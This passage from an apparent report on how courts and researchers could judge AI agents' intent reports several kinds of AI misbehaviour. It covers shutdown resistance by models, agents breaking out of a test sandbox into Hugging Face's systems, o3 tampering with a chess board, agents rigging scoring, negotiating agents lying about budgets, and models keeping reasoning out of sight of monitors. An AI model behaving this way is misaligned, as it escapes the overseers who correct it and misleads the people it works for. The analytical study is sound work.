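4. It aims at the result, either explicitly or implicitly.

The result does not have to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and expects to miss still intends to kill. Ashton adds that an agent that directly intends a result also directly intends any intermediate result it must cause on the way. This agrees with the calculation for the version in which the company needs the pages.

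The weak point is implicit aim, which requires only that the agent had an alternative it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this by arguing that courts do the same when they infer purpose from conduct, such as firing a loaded gun at another person's head. But the hospital's agent could always have chosen not to send the file, so it would have implicitly aimed at the disclosure even when the pages were merely in the file. Read literally, the condition makes every foreseen and avoidable result directly intended, which would leave few results for Ashton's next category to cover.

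An agent obliquely intends a result if it directly intends something else by its action and believes that the result is almost certain to follow, either from the action or from the action's success. Ashton's main example comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A plane's owner plants a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case. The insurance money is worth 100 to the owner, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths are worth some negative number *k*. Planting the bomb yields 100 + *k*. If the deaths were guaranteed, going shopping would yield only 1 + *k*, so the deaths are a side effect. (Ashton's wording of the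 smallest-set condition departs from the original, and taken literally it would make the deaths intended.)

Ashton concludes that the counterfactual definition needs a supplement, and proposes counting a side effect as obliquely intended if its probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The probability can be conditional on the plan succeeding. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the owner gets the explosion he wants, so he still obliquely intends them. Likewise, if the hospital's e-mail system usually fails, the agent may doubt that the pages will arrive. But if it knows they are in the file, it can be sure they will arrive if the surgeon's notes do.

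This makes the disclosure obliquely intended in the version where the pages are merely in the same file, provided the agent knew they were there. How much that matters depends on the level of fault the offence requires. Oblique intent is also a very wide category. Ashton notes that the plane's owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which is odd but harmless, since no law prohibits not shopping.

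Finally, an agent has ulterior intent when it is committed to doing something later if certain circumstances arise, and would then intend the result, directly or obliquely. Such a commitment is hard to prove in a person, but Ashton thinks it might be easier to prove in an algorithm whose policy no longer changes. If the hospital's agent has a fixed policy of sending whole records whenever an insurer disputes a code, it might have this kind of intent before any dispute occurs. Ashton worries that deploying such a system could already be a crime under the law on attempts.

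### Tests on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Nobody can read a utility function or a causal model directly from a language model, so Ward and colleagues proposed a second definition, based on behaviour. Under this definition, an agent intended a result if it changes what it does when a tester guarantees that result, and no smaller guarantee would have had the same effect. They prove that this definition agrees with their first one when the agent makes the best choice under every possible change to its environment and switches policy only for a strict improvement. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) also uses behaviour, but scores the evidence of intention across many similar scenarios.

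Ward and colleagues first applied their test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies. Researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it kept running to the end of the level. Since guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, Ward and colleagues concluded that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so they concluded that this agent had intended to get the coin. They acknowledged that they could not check every combination of results, which their definition requires. They did establish that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

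Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They gave it a scenario, changed the prompt so that a particular result was guaranteed, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed. In one scenario, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

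In another scenario, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped hinting when the user's opening message already mentioned a banana. It kept hinting when the message mentioned an apple instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it steered the user towards "monkey" first and then towards "banana", as an agent pursuing a means to an end should.

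In the last example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test leads to the questionable conclusion that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it taught the user unintentionally. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm. They think the teaching may have been intentional in that case, but GPT-4 could equally have intended only to translate, and taught the user as a side effect.

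The result is hard to interpret because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and told the model something new. The hospital would face the same problem if it tested its agent by writing "the company already has the psychiatric notes". If the agent then withheld the file, it might previously have intended to disclose the notes, or it might only now have noticed that the file contained them.

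A changed answer can also be weak evidence of intention. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a neutral sentence that named no action to an agent's partly written reasoning changed its preferred action in 9.6% of cases. A test of intention therefore needs many repeated comparisons with changes that should not matter. The apple in the banana game was such a comparison, but Ward and colleagues presented their exchanges with GPT-4 as demonstrations, not as measurements of how often it behaved this way.

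*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates their definition but assesses intent "at the design level", where a result is intentional if the algorithm's architecture was chosen to cause it. This may be a reasonable way to judge a developer, but it concerns the developer's aim, not the agent's.

### How the modelling choices affect the answer

To apply the counterfactual definition, an analyst must supply a utility function, a causal model and a set of alternatives. Changing any of them can change whether the agent counts as having intended an outcome, even if its log stays the same.

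Whether the agent intends the disclosure can also depend on its utility function. Take the version in which the pages are merely in the same file, and suppose that training also left the agent with a preference for complete files. If a complete file is worth 2, sending it yields 11. Guaranteeing settlement alone makes not sending worth 10, so the agent would still send the file. Only guaranteeing both settlement and disclosure removes its reason to send, so it intends both. If a complete file were worth 0.5 instead, sending would yield 9.5, guaranteeing settlement would be enough, and the disclosure would be a side effect again. The disclosure is therefore intended only if the agent values a complete file at more than the cost of sending it, and the hospital would have no obvious way to find that out.

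The function also has to cover situations that could not occur. Ashton asks whether the plane's owner should get the utility of an insurance payout in a world where the plane never exploded. Similarly, the hospital calculation needed a value for pages that arrive without anyone sending them.

The choice of variables matters because it determines which outcomes the analyst can guarantee separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley stops because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the same person intends his death. They suggest using a single variable if the agent cannot imagine one event without the other. In the hospital case, an analyst could separate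 "the company receives the pages" from "strangers learn about the patient's depression". The agent would then intend only the first, even if the company needed the pages, so a developer's lawyer would have good reason to prefer that model.

The choice of reference set can have just as much effect. Suppose the company needs the pages, and the analyst compares sending the file only with faxing the same pages, at a cost of 2. With disclosure guaranteed, faxing yields 8, less than the 9 from sending the file, so the agent no longer counts as intending the disclosure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action with doing nothing or with what people would normally expect, and sometimes with what society regards as the right choice. That last comparison could be useful to the hospital. If the pages are merely in the same file and removing them would cost 1 more, sending a redacted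 file yields 8. If redaction took no extra work, the redacted file would yield 9, the same as the full one. By this comparison, the agent intended to avoid the work of redaction, but the disclosure was still a side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. That is tolerable in thought experiments, where the author can stipulate the facts. But in a dispute about a real disclosure, each side could propose its own model, and the court would have to decide which one matched the agent's beliefs before using the calculation.

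### When the agent does not maximise anything

The definition assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, and uses this assumption to work out what the agent would have done differently. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a common justification for the assumption. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay to trade around this cycle and end up poorer, so competition may favour agents that behave as if they were maximising something. The same work calls this picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback.

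Suppose that the hospital's agent sends the whole record on every claim out of habit. An analyst can still write down 10*S* − *A* and calculate that the agent intended to settle the claim. But the agent would send the record even if the claim were already settled, so on Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition it did not send the record to settle the claim. The two definitions disagree because the agent does not meet the condition under which they are equivalent. The calculation shows what a maximiser with those preferences would have intended, so it is not evidence about an agent that lacks them.

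Language models seem to fall between these extremes. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models made coherent choices about economic content, but that economically irrelevant features also affected their choices. Such choices alone may not be enough to determine the missing utility function, because the same choice can fit different preferences. As *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the value of an action depends on how far ahead the agent plans and how it expects others to respond.

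A utility function that accurately predicts an agent's choices may not drive its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The utilities they fitted to these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. If the utilities worked as incentives, the models should have done better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for those outcomes only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

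The models could have done better, since telling them directly how important it was to perform well improved their work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The experiment measured writing quality rather than choices between actions, so elicited preferences might still influence what an agent does. But the result means that the hospital could not simply ask its agent how much it values complete files and put the answer into the formula.

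Oblique intent avoids some of these problems because it needs no utility function. The hospital would have to show that the agent believed the pages would almost certainly go to the company. But Ashton's definition still requires that the agent directly intended something by its action, even if nobody has to identify what. An agent that sends files purely out of habit, with no aim, would therefore not obliquely intend the disclosure, however sure it was that the pages were in the file. To hold anyone responsible for the disclosure, a court would need a rule that does not depend on the agent's aims.

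## Inferring intention from an agent's behaviour

Courts cannot observe what people intended, so they infer it from what people did. Gervais and Nay note in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that American criminal courts treat repeated acts, and adjustments in response to obstacles, as evidence of purpose. The hospital could look for similar evidence about its agent. Unlike a court trying a person, it can repeat the same claim with one detail changed and see what the agent does, hundreds of times if necessary.

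### Comparing an agent with the best and worst it could have done

Someone who wants a result usually acts in ways that make it likely. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, built a measure on that idea. They begin with a model of the agent's surroundings, called a Markov decision process. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. Software can then calculate three probabilities for any situation. Let *p* be the probability of the result if the agent follows its own policy, *H* the highest probability that any policy could have achieved, and *L* the lowest. Then:

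scope of agency = *H* − *L*

intention quotient = (*p* − *L*) / (*H* − *L*)

The scope of agency measures how much influence the agent had over the result. The intention quotient is 0 if the agent did as much as possible to avoid the result and 1 if it did as much as possible to bring it about.

Suppose the lowest possible chance of a collision was 0.1, the highest was 0.9, and the agent's policy gave a chance of 0.82. The scope of agency is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. If the lowest and highest chances had been 0.88 and 0.90, a quotient of 0.9 would mean very little, because the agent could hardly have affected the outcome.

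Harm usually follows a series of decisions, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope over all of them. They also average the quotient, but give more weight to moments when the agent had more influence. If the quotient was 0.9 at a moment with a scope of 0.8, and 0.4 at a moment with a scope of 0.2, the weighted average is 0.8. In their case study, they required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. If that condition was met, they counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour and 0.25 or less as evidence of the opposite.

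In the case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a crossing. The road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The analysis compared the car only with policies that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since any car can avoid collisions by staying parked. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so this one collision was not enough to determine whether the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

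They therefore generated counterfactual scenarios, variations on what happened that changed how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With twenty variations added to the original, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the average scope to 0.50, just enough to count as evidence that the car had acted to hit the pedestrian. They also tested two other driving policies. One scored 0.14, which is evidence that it was not trying to hit anyone. The other stayed at about 0.53 after a hundred scenarios, which was inconclusive. With the upper threshold set at 0.5, an investigator would have found that this car acted intentionally too.

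More fundamentally, the quotient does not distinguish aiming at a result from ignoring it. A car that paid no attention to pedestrians could also score highly. In the hospital case, the agent can send the file or not, so the lowest chance of disclosure is 0 and the highest is about 1. The quotient is then the proportion of runs in which the agent sends the file. An agent that always sends it scores 1 whether the coding company needs the psychiatric pages or they are merely in the same file. The counterfactual definitions, by contrast, treat the disclosure as a means in the first case and a side effect in the second.

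A low score can also mislead, because an agent that aims at a result but is bad at achieving it will look as if it is not trying. This may be what happened when Claude lost money running a vending machine. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out what the agent believes, and for this reason among others they claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention. The method also requires an accurate model of the environment, and if the agent is a neural network, someone has to translate it into a policy for that model.

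### Questioning a decision program

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that works like cross-examination, answering questions about what a program would have decided if the facts had been different. In the paper's example, a self-driving car enters a junction without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide.

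The self-driving car might have made a reasonable mistake, been too impatient to care whether it crashed, or been looking for a chance to crash, perhaps as part of an insurance fraud. All three explanations fit the collision, but they predict different answers to two questions.

| Type of car | Could a different signal have made it wait? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
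|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking | No | Yes, to lure the other car into its path |

To answer such questions, the investigator starts from the car's log and loosens some of the recorded facts. For example, "signalling right" can become "any signal", and an exact position can become a range. The tool runs the car's program with symbols in place of those values to find every possible path through the code. It then uses a solver, which either proves that a statement is true in every case or produces a case in which it is false. The investigator can then ask whether the car *might* have waited in at least one of the altered situations, or *would* have moved in all of them.

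Judson and colleagues tested the tool on three simulated cars they had trained: a reasonable car penalized heavily for crashing, an impatient car rewarded only for speed, and a crash-seeking car rewarded mainly for crashes. When the tool varied another car's signal, it found a case in which the reasonable car waited, and proved that the impatient and crash-seeking cars always moved. When it also varied the other car's position, the impatient car still always moved, but the crash-seeking car sometimes waited. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, though those involving a range of positions took two to five minutes.

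This is better evidence than a quotient, because the questions cover situations in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. The researchers also knew what each car's training had rewarded, so they could check the answers. But they knew in advance which three explanations to compare. In a real investigation, an investigator would have to think of the right explanation before the tool could test it.

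The tool can also expose ordinary bugs, because it examines the whole program. In another test, a program calculated body mass index from pounds and inches as if they were kilograms and metres, and wrongly classified a patient as low risk. The part of the program that assessed the risk worked correctly, so examining it alone would not have revealed the mistake. An investigator at the hospital might similarly find that the agent had asked for the surgeon's notes but the records system had exported everything.

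However, the tool needs the program's code and a reliable log of the program's inputs. It also assumes that the program always makes the same decision for the same input, and it did not support deep neural networks. The hospital's agent runs on a deep neural network that the hospital probably cannot inspect, and language models' output is often partly random. The hospital can still edit the claim and run the agent again, but this would show only how often the agent makes a disclosure in those runs, without proving what it would do in others. Even if a hundred altered claims produced no disclosure, some other wording in an insurer's letter might produce one.

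### Persistence and improvisation

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intention in people. They argue that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without deciding whether it has a mind.

In one experiment, an agent had to build a working web server that checks users' identities. The researchers introduced four kinds of failure: missing software, a lack of permission to use certain files, another program occupying the connection the agent needed, and corrupted settings. They ran fifty trials and randomised the order and severity of the failures. The agent never switched to a different goal, even in trials where it gave up. It almost never just repeated a failed command, and usually tried another approach, such as rewriting the server in a different programming language. It succeeded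 more often when all four kinds of failure were present than when the failures were mild. Gervais and Nay suggest that severe failures forced it to abandon an approach it would otherwise have kept patching.

In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence. One had instructions to keep the cost down, keep its options open and get access to the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a suggested strategy. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the exchanges allowed. The agents proposed terms that were not in their instructions, and sometimes misled each other, for instance by inventing a budget limit.

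An agent that never changed its goal in fifty trials could still do so up to about 6% of the time, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, about one set of fifty trials in 22 would contain no changes, and a hospital with a thousand disputed claims a year would see about sixty. The trials also involved only one task, so running many more of them would still provide little evidence about how the agent handles insurance claims.

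Gervais and Nay do not name the model they tested, and they give few figures beyond the numbers of trials and the absence of goal changes. They report that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiments and did the preliminary evaluation with minimal human steering. A court would want to know how Claude Code decided whether a goal had changed, and whether a person had checked those decisions.

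Persistence at an assigned task may also show only that the agent follows instructions. An agent that tries a new route whenever one is blocked is, in Dennett's sense, easier to predict as something with a goal, but its persistence doesn't show whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it. The hospital already knows that its agent was trying to settle the claim. It wants to know whether the agent also intended the disclosure, which nobody asked for. A more useful experiment would block only the psychiatric pages and let the surgeon's notes through. If the agent then looked for another way to send the psychiatric pages, that would be evidence that it was aiming to send them.

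The invented budget limits are more interesting, because the instructions did not mention them and they could help to lower the price. An agent that invented a limit in order to pay less would have intended the deception as a means. But language models are trained on many negotiations, in which people often claim that they can't afford more, so the agent may have been writing what a buyer typically says. One way to find out would have been to tell some of the buying agents that the seller had already accepted their lowest price. If those agents still claimed to have a limited budget, the aim of saving money would not explain the claim.

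### Scoring how intentional a system seems

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test that combines several signs of intention into one score. An evaluator gives a system between 0 and 4 points for each of five qualities:

- purpose: its behaviour centres on a stable objective
- foresight: it anticipates what its actions will lead to
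- volition: it starts actions that nobody prompted
- temporal commitment: it keeps to its plan over time and after interruptions
- coherence: its steps and explanations fit together as means to an end

The total score is the average of the five. A score below 1 is level 0, from 1 to just under 2 is level 1, from 2 to just under 3 is level 2, from 3 to just under 3.6 is level 3, and 3.6 or higher is level 4. Chiappetta and Mahari want human oversight to increase with the level. For example, a system that drafts contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, so they suggest that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses.

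Averaging hides large differences between systems. An agent that scores 4 for purpose, foresight and volition, 0 for temporal commitment and 3 for coherence has an average of 3.0, which puts it at level 3. A system that scores 3 for everything has the same average and level. But the first drops its plan whenever something interrupts it, while the second usually carries on. On Bratman's account, that difference could decide whether a system has intentions at all. If the first agent scored 2 for coherence instead of 3, its average would fall to 2.8 and it would move down to level 2.

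Chiappetta and Mahari describe the test as a proposal that nobody has validated. They defer the questions of whether different evaluators would agree on the scores, where the boundaries between levels should be in each field, and whether a system could behave differently while being scored.

Even a validated version of the test would describe what a system is generally like, not why it took a particular action. A very purposeful agent, like a very purposeful person, can attach the wrong document by accident. The paper suggests that developers could lower a system's score by giving it less memory or limiting how far ahead it plans. That might make the hospital's agent safer, but it would not change what the agent had been aiming to do when it sent the file. The test is better suited to deciding how closely to supervise an agent than to determining what it intended.

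### Testing rival explanations

The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that worrying behaviour by AI models is often compatible with benign explanations. *Model Incrimination* (2026) describes a simple procedure for investigating such cases, in which investigators list the possible explanations and then test them. The paper also presents six environments, built for investigators to practise on, in which models behave in worrying ways.

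Four kinds of test would help the hospital. It could clarify the instruction, for example by telling the agent to send only pages that bear on the disputed code. It could remove the supposed benefit by using claims that the psychiatric pages could not help settle. It could reword the request without changing its meaning. And it could repeat each version many times, since a single run may be a fluke. The likely results depend on why the agent sent the pages.

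| Why the agent sent the pages | After a clearer instruction | When the pages cannot help | When the hospital rewords the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win the claim | May stop or continue | Stops | Little change |
| It misread an ambiguous instruction | Stops | Continues | May change |
| Habit of sending whole records | May stop or continue | Continues | Little change |
| Occasional random error | Same low rate | Same low rate | Same low rate |

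Removing the benefit is the most informative of these tests because it distinguishes an attempt to win from the other explanations in the table. Giving a clearer instruction is a weaker test, since an agent that was trying to win might also obey it.

A re-examination of shutdown experiments shows how such tests can change a conclusion. Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Some people took this as a sign of self-preservation. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, rebuilt the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting problems and then submit its answers. Partway through, it learned that its next request would shut the machine down before it could submit anything. The model counted as complying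 only if it made that request immediately.

| Version of the experiment | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

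Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs each. If Gemini had been trying to preserve itself, the threat of replacement should have made it resist more, and finishing the maths should not have led it to comply with shutdown. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival.

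Besides clarifying the order of priorities, the new instruction told Gemini to keep making requests, because the team had noticed that it sometimes made none, thinking that this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the improvement from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining how to comply. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes this as a general difficulty with such tests. It reports that changing the prompt or the environment was by far its best way to check an explanation, but that it can be hard to know what a change has affected. It recommends combining several methods. In one of its cases, DeepSeek R1 had deceived someone, apparently to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up for it.

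Other results suggest that clear instructions do not always work. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Here too, the wording and position of the instruction made a difference, but some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to. Google DeepMind's team tried an earlier set of Palisade's clarified prompts and found them less effective than its own. An explanation that fits Gemini under one set of instructions may therefore not fit another model, or even Gemini under a different set.

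There is also disagreement about what the clearer instruction showed. A reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued that the models may have recognised that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, but given more weight to an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that this would be a narrow kind of self-preservation, dependent on the user's task, and that the experiment gave little evidence of a general kind.

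The re-examination changed the verdict on why the models resisted, which matters for safety, but it left open whether they resisted intentionally. Both sides' explanations could make the resistance intentional. If a model removes a shutdown script's permission to run so that it can finish its maths, it intends to prevent the shutdown as a means to finishing. It may have misunderstood what the user permitted, but a person who breaks a lock because he wrongly believes the owner asked him to still breaks it on purpose.

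An experiment's design can create problems that later tests cannot fix. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026) warns that conflicting instructions and hints in the environment can produce interesting behaviour that reveals little about a model's motives. The hospital's instructions might conflict in this way if one line called for full documentation and another for privacy.

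### Seeing intention where there may be none

People had similar difficulties interpreting animals' behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that people do not want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. But researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it.

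Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and had to use the website on the model's behalf.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise experiments without suitable controls. In one study of whether models hide their abilities, researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did. The models may equally have been following instructions. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as good evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected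 moves because they might be meant to confuse the opponent, although such moves may just be bad.

One of their suggestions is to keep the structure of an experiment but make the story harmless. If a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, researchers could check whether it also wavers between recommending two desserts when its instructions favour one and its information favours the other. If it does, the wavering may be a general response to conflicting instructions. The hospital could replace the psychiatric notes with equally irrelevant pages about a sprained wrist. If the agent sent those just as often, its behaviour would probably have little to do with what the psychiatric notes said.

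Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that AI systems cannot scheme, and some later work addresses part of their criticism. Schlatter and colleagues, for instance, ran many thousands of trials in their shutdown experiments and systematically varied the instructions.

Ordinary people readily attribute guilty states of mind to machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), the philosophers Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave about 500 people a story in which a human, a group or a robot, depending on the version, knowingly risks causing serious harm. Participants attributed to all three a similar degree of recklessness and desire to cause harm. Even when they could say that the robot had these states only metaphorically, they generally did not.

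The participants' judgements are evidence of how people use words like "knew" and "wanted", and perhaps of how a jury would react to an AI agent. They are not evidence that the robot had an intention, because the participants had only a story to judge from, and what the robot knew was given in the story. In the early twentieth century, people were also confident about the abilities of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The horse was responding to unintended cues from its trainer, and the number of people convinced had no bearing on whether it could count.

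The same caution applies to witnesses. If the billing clerk testified that the agent "was determined to get that file out", a court could reasonably ask what the clerk saw it do. Testimony that the agent tried three different ways of sending the psychiatric pages after the hospital blocked them would be useful evidence. But if the agent sent one file with a confident message, the clerk's impression would add very little to the log.

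## Reasoning records and internal states as evidence

Unlike the clerk, the agent wrote while it worked. Suppose the hospital obtains its reasoning record and finds this line just before the agent sent the file: "The psychiatric notes show she was fit for surgery, so including them should win the claim." It reads like a confession that the disclosure was a means to an end. But it is good evidence of that only if three things are true:

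1. The record really does state that aim.
2. The stated aim caused the agent to send the pages.
3. The record is complete, so no other influence is missing from it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that reason in human language as an opportunity, because people can check their reasoning for "the intent to misbehave". It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will escape notice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this kind of monitoring as a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold. A monitor can still be useful if it catches many problems across thousands of runs, but a court deciding about a single run needs some assurance that the record of that run is right.

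### Reading the stated aim

Even working out what aim a record states can be difficult. OpenAI describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how a test or training task works and what it rewards. A model may correctly infer that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. After training that focused on capabilities, this reasoning became so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested.

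The hospital's agent might have written: "Reviewers usually want complete files. This may be an exercise. Attach everything." It could have been trying to win the claim, to satisfy an imagined examiner, or to follow what it took to be hospital policy. Including the psychiatric pages could be a means to any of these aims. A record can therefore be good evidence that the agent meant to include certain pages, even if its ultimate aim is unclear.

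### Testing whether the aim caused the action

Davidson asked whether a reason caused the act. Researchers test this for a model's written reasons by adding an influence they control, then checking whether it changes the model's behaviour and whether the reasoning reveals it.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses several tests of this kind on twelve models. One adds a hint about the answer to a science question. Another gives the model an incentive to answer wrongly. A third adds stored information about the user that could affect the model's advice, and a fourth suggests an incorrect moral judgement. A separate monitor reads the reasoning and some context, but not the final answer, and tries to identify the influence.

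Suppose that in such a test, a model chooses answer B in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 runs with a hint that suggests B. The hint probably accounts for about 50 of those 60 answers. Suppose also that the reasoning mentions the hint in only 20 of the 60 runs. At most about 10 of the other 40 answers would have been B anyway, so in roughly 30 or more runs the record leaves out what changed the answer. The runs without a hint are essential because a model can also mention a hint that made no difference.

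*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model did something from what steps it took. A reasoning record could be reliable about the steps but not about the reason. For example, a hospital's agent searching a large archive for one patient's notes may need to write down where it has looked, but it can prefer a thick file to a thin one without recording that preference.

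Investigators could also test the apparent confession by giving the agent claims that the psychiatric notes cannot help settle. If the agent still sends the notes, and still writes that they should win the claim, winning probably isn't why it sends them.

### What the record leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI was likely to change. By December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The accompanying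 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), said some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

One of those properties is that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to the institute's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes. Deciding which pages to attach to a claim is presumably much easier than even the 6-minute problems, so the hospital could not assume that its agent would need to write out its reasoning.

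Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. The hospital cannot simply rely on its action log either, because in simulated tests a monitor that saw only actions missed more forbidden behaviour by recent models than by earlier ones. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

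A bad aim in an agent's reasoning record is a good reason to investigate, but a record that shows no bad aim is only weak evidence of innocence. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise these systems.

### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI's technical report describes how, in July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software vulnerabilities, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. From 8 July, some of them reached the internet anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its production systems. They also downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model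 carried out most of this activity, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised shared message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

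OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI did not intend those actions. But if the agents entered Hugging Face's systems to get solutions, entering was a means to their end, and under most of the accounts of intention discussed so far, they intended to enter.

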